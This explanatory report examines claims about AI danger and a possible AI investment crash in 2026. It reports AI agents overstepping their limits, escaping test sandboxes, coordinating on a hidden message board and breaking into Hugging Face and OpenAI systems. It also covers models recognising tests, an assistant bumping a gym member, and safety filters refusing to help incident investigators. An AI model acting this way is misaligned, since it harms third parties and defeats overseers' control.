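# Is advanced AI more dangerous than leaders realise, and could the AI boom collapse quickly?

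## The two claims and the terms they use

Commentators on artificial intelligence (AI) often make two claims together. One is that the most capable AI systems are advancing faster than governments, companies and the public can control them, and that leaders underestimate this. The other is that the investment boom that pays for these systems could end abruptly. Both claims became more prominent in the autumn of 2026, after staff and executives of AI laboratories (the companies that build the leading models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic) issued warnings in September and AI shares fell in October and November. Each claim has several parts, and people who seem to disagree about a claim are sometimes discussing different parts of it.

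### Models, agents and how to measure them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing prose, answering exam questions and programming a computer. A model loses the "frontier" label when better ones appear, so any statement about frontier models needs a date. An agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, and carries out a task over many steps with little human input. For example, a system that compares air fares, fills in the booking form and pays is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends a flight is not. Because agents take actions, they can do damage that advice alone cannot.

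The most quoted measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks from software and research. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if a model completes 90% of the tasks that take a person ten minutes, 50% of those that take two hours, and 10% of those that take a full day, its 50% time horizon is two hours.

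The two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear goals and automatic marking. METR (2026), a note by one of the original paper's main authors, adds that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that some work is only worth handing over at a success rate of 98% or more. The estimates are also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5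 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Time horizons from before and after that date may therefore not be directly comparable.

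An agent's skill matters most in research on AI. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Suppose people need twelve months to build a new generation of model, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The later steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the total never exceeds two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months. If the supply of chips or the length of experiments sets the pace instead, each generation saves perhaps a week and progress speeds up little. A paper that more than twenty researchers published in September 2026 calls the fast case an "intelligence explosion", in which advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), a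 summary in Russian, notes that the paper also concedes uncertainty about the consequences, partly because new supply chains take time to build.

### The first claim: danger, belief and the gap

The first claim raises three questions that need different evidence: how large the danger is, how large leaders believe it is, and whether the two differ.

The dangers of advanced AI include misuse, loss of control, and disruption of the systems that society depends on, such as electricity, payments, hospitals and communications. Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and the AI does what they ask, such as finding weaknesses in a bank's software or explaining how to grow a pathogen. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop or correct them. Disruption can have many causes, such as an attacker with AI help, an AI agent that nobody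 can stop, or an ordinary fault in software that thousands of firms share, so an outage by itself is not evidence for any one of them.

Definitions of loss of control vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with input from more than 100 experts, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it much more broadly, to include behaviour such as operating beyond the scope that designers or operators intended (reproduced in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*). The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia whose user wanted a place in a gym class. The assistant reportedly exploited a software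 bug and removed another member from the waiting list. This arguably counts as loss of control under the bill's wording, but it falls far short of the international report's definition.

Stix and colleagues instead propose degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, possibly at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The gym booking would be a deviation. The scale is useful because it makes clear that an incident of one kind is not proof of another.

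Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for the severe cases. The systems must have the capability to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use it that way, and people must have deployed them where they have, or can gain, the access needed to do harm. A laboratory test usually covers only one of these conditions. For example, a model that can copy itself to another server when researchers tell it to has the capability, but this doesn't establish whether it would do so unprompted. Experts disagree widely about how likely the three conditions are to occur together. Some find the idea implausible, while others think even extinction is possible.

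Any claim about the size of the danger has to give both a probability and a severity, and sources define severity differently. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* reports on a survey that counted as catastrophic any harm that could cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible damage. A purely financial disaster could meet that definition, so the survey's percentages are not comparable with the extinction percentages that some laboratory staff have given. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* distinguishes "crisis risks", which could cause panic and even deaths, from the end of civilisation, and takes only crisis risks seriously. Claims about danger also need a time frame. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says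 that his existential fears do not concern current systems, and that he thinks the risk from human misuse is higher over the next year or two.

Leaders, in this claim, are the people with authority to restrain AI or to commit others to it: heads of government, legislators, regulators and company boards. They do not all have the same information. A regulator may see confidential test results, while a legislator may have only public testimony and a hospital group's board may have little beyond a supplier's assurances. In the survey that Burnham describes, the experts placed the main responsibility for AI risks on developers and on governments and regulators. Peter Slattery, one of the survey's co-authors, says that many organisations still treat AI risk as a compliance issue or a distant concern. Interviews or board minutes would be needed to establish that they believe this.

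Leaders' actions don't reliably show how dangerous they think AI is. According to GZERO Media, President Trump rejected a proposal from the head of Anthropic to pace AI development because it might forfeit America's lead over China. He could have reasoned that way whether he thought the danger was small or large. The same is true of a laboratory that keeps building what it describes as dangerous because it expects less careful rivals to build it anyway.

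Judging whether leaders underestimate the danger means comparing their estimate with the best available one for the same harm over the same period. If the best available estimate put the chance of a specified disaster within five years at 10%, and a minister put it at 1%, the minister would be underestimating it. Few ministers give figures, and the claim is more often about the information leaders receive. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist quoted by The Indian Express, argues that the White House is getting flawed information about the risks. He could be right even if the danger turned out to be modest. Leaders can also be more frightened than the evidence warrants.

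Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so early action may entrench measures that do not work and late action may leave society exposed. A leader who waited for proof could look badly wrong in hindsight without having misread the evidence available at the time.

### Who pays whom

The boom depends on a chain of purchases. People and firms pay the laboratories for subscriptions and for use of their models. The laboratories need enormous amounts of computing power to train and run those models, and they rent much of it from cloud companies, which own the computers. The cloud companies buy chips, land, buildings and electrical equipment. Some firms have more than one role. Alphabet, Google's parent company, trains its own models and rents computers to others.

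A hyperscaler is a very large cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. A neocloud is a smaller company, usually built with borrowed money, that rents out AI computing power. In a downturn, a hyperscaler can draw on profits from shopping, software or advertising, while a neocloud relies mainly on rental income.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, which here are mostly data centres and chips. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, December 2025) put it at between $72 billion and $125 billion a year for each of the large technology companies. The companies spend this money before the income arrives, so they fund it with profits from elsewhere in the business, money from new shareholders and, increasingly, bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. A July 2026 opinion article in The Spectator Australia cites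 a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that AI companies would sell $570 billion of bonds that year. The companies owe interest on those bonds even if the data centres have no customers.

Companies in the chain often report their income as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A laboratory that takes in $2 billion in December has a run rate of $24 billion. If its monthly revenue rose steadily from $0.5 billion in January, it earned $15 billion over the year. The run rate is what the company would earn if every coming month matched December, but customers who can cancel next month have not committed to a year of spending.

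Some of the money comes from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from it. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends it all on the maker's chips, the laboratory gets its computers and the chip maker reports $10 billion of extra sales, but no outside customer has paid either of them. The arrangement can work out well if paying users turn up later, but otherwise the supplier loses both its customer and its investment. Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, a Financial Times commentary from November 2026, cites figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own: nearly 29% of AI firms' investment deals are in other AI firms, and more than half of the investment that AI firms receive comes from other AI firms.

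### The second claim: prices, investment and speed

The second claim also divides into three: whether AI assets are overpriced, whether investment will fall, and whether it will fall quickly.

In a bubble, prices are well above what later earnings can justify, and the expectation of further rises holds them up. Because those earnings are not yet known, nobody can confirm a bubble while it lasts, although people can have good reasons to suspect one. They can do so without having a low opinion of AI. Fortune (2025) quoted Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, calling the situation "kind of an industrial bubble", and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicting that people would overinvest and lose money. Both men's companies were investing heavily in AI.

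In market reporting, a correction is a fall of more than 10% from a share index's high, and a bear market is a fall of more than 20%. An index that peaks at 100 is in a correction at 89 and in a bear market at 79. Both terms describe share prices, not what companies spend.

A company's share price can halve while its investment continues. For example, a cloud company's shares might trade at $100 while it spends $40 billion a year on data centres, funded by profits from its other businesses. Investors then lose faith in what the data centres will earn, and the shares fall to $50. No money has left the company, because shareholders have traded existing shares with one another at a lower price. The company can spend $40 billion again next year, and may have to if it has signed contracts with builders and chip suppliers. A neocloud would find it harder to keep spending because it depends on lenders,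 who take share prices into account.

Investment can also shrink slowly, as companies finish the buildings they have begun and order fewer each year. A quick fall generally needs something that forces companies to cut spending, such as a loan that no lender will renew or a large tenant that stops paying rent. The Spectator Australia describes how a "sudden stop" could happen if price wars hold revenue down, chips go out of date, customers doubt the product's worth and local opposition delays construction, while companies still owe interest on their debt. Each step is plausible, but the article doesn't specify how bad returns would have to be, or for how long, before companies with large profits from other businesses stopped investing.

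For the second claim, a collapse means a sharp fall in AI investment within a year or two, with borrowers defaulting on their debts. A fall in share prices alone does not count, however steep. If capital spending on AI halved within eighteen months and several neoclouds missed debt payments, that would be a collapse even if share prices had since recovered.

### Dangerous and overpriced at once

The two claims are logically independent. How dangerous AI is depends on what the systems can do, what they tend to do and who can stop them. Whether AI shares are overpriced depends on how particular companies' profits compare with what buyers of the shares expected. Competition can keep those profits low however capable the technology becomes. Martin gives the example of the internet, which worked well but still crashed the markets a quarter of a century ago.

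AI could also be dangerous even if it disappoints. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion article from September 2026, predicts that AI will mostly disappoint, but still warns of "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives", meaning systems that do harm because they fall short. AI could also turn out to be manageable and profitable, in which case both claims would be wrong.

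Events in one area can still affect the other. A serious accident could frighten lenders, and a shortage of money could slow the training of new models. The same companies also supply much of the testimony on both questions. GZERO Media points out that laboratories preparing to sell shares to the public gain from describing their models as all-powerful, and Prothom Alo reports the same suspicion among sceptics. That is a reason to look for confirmation from people who don't stand to profit, though a company can profit from warning of danger and still be right.

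## The warnings from inside the AI laboratories in September 2026

In September 2026, researchers and executives at the leading AI laboratories publicly warned that they might lose control of the systems they are building. A junior researcher resigned, one of his senior colleagues gave a percentage estimate of the chance of human extinction, and the head of Anthropic called for slower progress. At the end of the month, scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined academics in publishing a paper about AI that builds AI. Their reasons overlap enough to be presented as one argument, though some of its premises have much better evidence than others.

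### What they said

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, left Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had taken it in but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

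Coxon also wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. But IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction and could at worst break into computer systems and perhaps damage infrastructure. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

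Evan Hubinger replied the next day. He leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He too said that current models are not an extinction threat. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how to supervise AI systems, also endorsed Coxon's posts in a personal capacity.

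Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, behaving equally badly, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

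Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support because they are legally difficult.
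3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

He did not propose a halt. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous system behaves. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

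More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned Amodei's proposal into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

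*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 28 September and has 22 authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, whose work helped to found modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to Qubit's Hungarian report *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). They ask governments to find out how much AI research the companies have automated, develop ways to constrain a sudden acceleration, and draw up emergency plans.

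Some of the same people had made an earlier version of the argument in May 2024, when Bengio, Hinton and 23 others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* summarises their case that highly capable general systems might arrive within the current decade or the next, that governments' plans did not match that possibility, and that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. They proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. The 2026 version adds figures from inside the laboratories on how much research AI already does.

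### The argument they share

The speakers differ in tone and in what they want done, but most of what they said fits five premises:

1. The capabilities of AI systems are rising fast.
2. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could make capabilities rise faster still.
3. Methods of controlling AI systems are not keeping up.
4. Competition stops any one company from slowing down on its own.
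5. The risk is therefore greater than current policy assumes.

Extinction warnings also depend on an assumption missing from the list, that a system people can't control would do something terrible. Häggström (2025) makes this assumption explicit in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He argues that machines far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world are possible and may come soon, and that their goals may conflict with human welfare unless developers succeed at alignment. He relies partly on the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems, for example, would prove more with more computers and none after a shutdown. Häggström also cites experiments in which current models misbehaved, but hostility in far more capable systems is still a prediction.

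### How fast capabilities are rising

METR's time horizons support the claim of fast progress, at least in software. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, re-estimated them on a revised set of tasks, so its figures differ from METR's older ones. The 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the overall growth. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

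The rate of growth depends heavily on the period chosen. METR's January figures doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, or about 17-fold a year, but roughly every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, or less than fourfold a year. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. All three rates are fast, but a government that planned for fourfold growth would be badly unprepared for 17-fold growth.

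METR then ran short of hard tasks. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to guess it. Models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours could then get almost the same test results. The longer tasks in METR's November update should help.

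The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that progress sped up in 2024, to about 15 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra works out at nearly the same rate, about 16 points a year.

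The steady rise in Epoch's index fits poorly with Amodei's statement that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026. An acceleration that large should show up in the index unless it was confined to unreleased models. Amodei may well have had those in mind, since he sees Anthropic's unreleased systems and Epoch mostly does not. A one-point gain also doesn't represent a fixed improvement in real work, so usefulness could be growing faster even if the index rises steadily. But the public evidence up to September pointed to fast and fairly steady progress since 2024, not a sudden acceleration that summer.

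### How much AI research AI does

AI has helped to build AI for years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives examples such as finding better algorithms for training neural networks, writing code for new systems, and running experiments to improve them. The new claim is about how much of this work AI now does, and most of the figures come from the AI companies themselves.

One of two measures Anthropic has published is Claude's share of the code that staff approve and add to the company's software, which rose from a few per cent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. This exaggerates how much of the research Claude does, because writing code is only one part of research. For example, a scientist might do most of the thinking by spending a week deciding which experiment to run, then ask Claude to write all the code.

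Anthropic's other measure, which is more relevant to the question, is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings, and a model may overrate its own independence. The rise is so large that it probably reflects a real change, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

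A project's speed does not rise in proportion to AI's share of the work, and most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last tasks that only people could do. If a project takes 100 days and Claude does 26 days' worth of it instantly, people still need 74 days for the rest, so the project goes about 35% faster. If Claude did 90 days' worth, the project would take ten days and go ten times faster. The rise from 1% to 26% could have had a modest effect so far and still be an early sign of a much larger one.

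OpenAI gave similar evidence in September, when it said that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), added that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. An agent that needs help at several points still saves time, but it can't yet run a research programme unsupervised.

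Chan and colleagues are most concerned about what would follow full automation of AI research. A few thousand people now work on frontier AI research, and because companies can copy AI systems and run them side by side, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Qubit reports that some of the modelling cited in the paper projects a tenfold speed-up within a year and a half of full automation, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The models describe a situation that has never occurred. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, notes that the paper also lists hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns as factors that could slow or prevent such an acceleration.

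### Whether control is falling behind

Control has no agreed measure like the time horizon for capability, so nobody can plot the two together and see the gap widen. The evidence is mostly failures and experts' reports about their own work. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes a particularly concrete case at Anthropic, which trains its models partly in simulated environments where they learn tasks by trial and error. Although the company takes safety seriously, it found that its safety checks were struggling to keep up with how fast it created new environments, and it froze and overhauled parts of the system.

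Extra time would help with a problem like that, because staff can inspect more environments if fewer arrive each week. Hubinger's concern is harder to fix. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. If nobody knows how to align a system more intelligent than its supervisors, careful management won't solve the problem. More time might let researchers find a method, but nobody can say how much they would need.

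Häggström points out that a finite set of tests can't cover every situation a model will meet after release. He also says safety testing becomes circular if a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, because developers can then rely on the results only if they already trust the model. Coxon said in an interview that models recognising tests had become a routine part of his work, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

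Some evidence points the other way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and thinks Anthropic's plans are badly inadequate, concedes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic now uses AI to automate some of its alignment research, so safety work may also speed up. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that automation speeds up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, a company's deliberation or society's response. That seems plausible at least for deliberation and public response, since faster programming doesn't make boards or parliaments meet much more often.

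There is good evidence that control lags behind capability in specific procedures at certain companies. The claim that it will also lag for future superintelligent systems rests on the judgement of the people trying to work out how to control them. Their judgement deserves some weight, especially as Hubinger was describing the limits of his own team's work, but it is weaker evidence than the capability trends.

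### Whether competition prevents a slowdown

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both slow down. If only one does, it loses customers and staff to the other, which builds the dangerous system anyway. Each company therefore keeps going whatever it expects the other to do, and the race continues even though neither wants it.

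During 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, arguing that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful rivals, Gulf News reports. American companies and officials similarly fear that slowing down would give China the lead. Axios adds that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, so a slowdown would also be costly at home.

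Taken literally, the premise is too strong. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators before any rival did. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he was worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. The evidence fits the weaker claim that a company can accept short pauses and moderate disadvantages but will not give up its position for long unless others do the same.

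Amodei thinks that competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic recruits people who like its safety practices, he writes, and rivals then adopt those practices so as not to lose candidates. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to improve how others race to it, which is a bad trade if even the best company's standards are too low. Job candidates can reward a company for visible practices such as outside audits, but they have less influence over whether it gives up a year's lead, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

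### Whether the risk exceeds what policy assumes

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The best-supported part of the complaint about policy is that it moves too slowly. If time horizons double every four months, a law that takes two years to pass would come into force when they were 64 times longer than when drafting began.

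Funding was another sign of the mismatch in 2024. The US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the Science paper. The comparison is rough, since the FDA inspects a vast number of products, but $10 million was very little for an institute meant to examine the industry's most advanced systems.

Access is also patchy. CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1 with security bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute, although the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to report how much of their research is automated, how quickly they are progressing and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, which implies that officials do not already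 have this information.

The claims about capability and control support the conclusion that policy moves too slowly for the technology, but they can't show whether policymakers assume the risk is low. Gulf News reports that the US government's security concerns delayed recent releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that officials took at least some of the dangers seriously.

### Whether the warnings were marketing

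Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when these warnings appeared, which made sceptics suspect a sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different conflict of interest, which is that a slowdown agreed at that point could help Anthropic keep its lead over its competitors. The company had become profitable and was reportedly telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf welcomes regulation and accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

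These suspicions are more plausible for some speakers than for others. Amodei had an obvious financial interest, although a promise to slow down could also put investors off. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and would have received shares after six, so he left without any. He could still have wanted attention or held shares from his years at OpenAI, but it is hard to see his resignation as an attempt to raise Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger wrote his 2025 essay for colleagues at Anthropic and published it later, so it is unlikely that he wrote it to attract investors.

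The companies also have reasons to play the danger down. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have long warned about superintelligence, discuss this in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They note that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but left it out when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023. They also argue that a speaker's motive doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Judging the risk requires examining the technology itself.

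People outside the companies have said much the same. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Most of the September paper's authors work at universities or research institutes, but they are not all equally independent of the companies. The paper lists the economist Anton Korinek at both the University of Virginia and Anthropic, and Dawn Song at Berkeley, though Qubit describes her as a vice-president for AI research at Meta. The academics also rely on the laboratories' own figures for how much research AI does. They can check the reasoning from those figures, but their agreement doesn't show that the figures are right.

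In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the November issue of Prospect, Philip Ball argues that the whole debate gives the AI industry too much authority. He complains that journalists treated the builders of AI as the people who must know best. He says the industry has set the terms of the discussion by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and on the myth of the lone genius. His criticism of the coverage is fair, because skill at training models doesn't make someone an expert on how governments, armies or hospitals will respond to them. The criticism affects how much to trust the speakers, but it doesn't settle whether time horizons are growing or whether safety checks have failed.

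### What a 10% estimate is worth

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" in an AFP interview carried by Gulf News. A weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain can be checked, because over many such days it should rain on about one in ten. Nobody can check an extinction forecast this way, because there are no earlier cases to count. Hinton conceded much of the point when, after giving the 10% figure, he added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes both halves of his remark, but headlines that kept only the 10% left out an important qualification.

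Häggström also accepts that no reliable estimates exist, yet judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages. He defends acting on such judgements because the stakes are so high. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 10% chance to 800 million. If an estimate of 10% were ten times too high, a regulator would still have reason to act on the remaining 1%. Häggström is wary of taking this argument too far, because multiplying tiny, invented probabilities by enormous losses can seem to justify almost anything.

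Häggström also shows why a risk that looks tolerable once may not be tolerable when taken repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development as a whole. If companies instead accepted 2% for each new model, and the risks were independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49%. Häggström would therefore require developers to show before release that the risk is small, rather than require critics to prove that it is large. Abbass, who thinks the situation is still controllable, also wants governments to regulate AI, with rules they can adapt quickly as the technology changes.

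## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without being told to. The break-in was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have each published an account, so the public knows far more about it than about most failures inside AI laboratories.

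### From the first note to the disclosure

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a particular weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. Some tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, in a sandbox (a virtual computer closed off from other systems).

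Agents had been getting round such limits since the spring. On 12 May, during training, one left a note for others in an internal service that supplied the sandboxes with software. By 26 May an agent had used the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who later handled the security response did not know that the notes had grown into a message board. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service. OpenAI opened a security investigation and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

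By the next day agents were communicating again. One with an impossible task posted a request for help, and within hours more than 50 had joined in. On 10 July an agent found on the public internet working login details for Hugging Face accounts. On 11 July agents got into servers that process Hugging Face's data, and by the following morning they had spread through more of its network. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

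Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company could not say whose. Its staff had used AI to spot the attack and sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

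OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. He writes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials the agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

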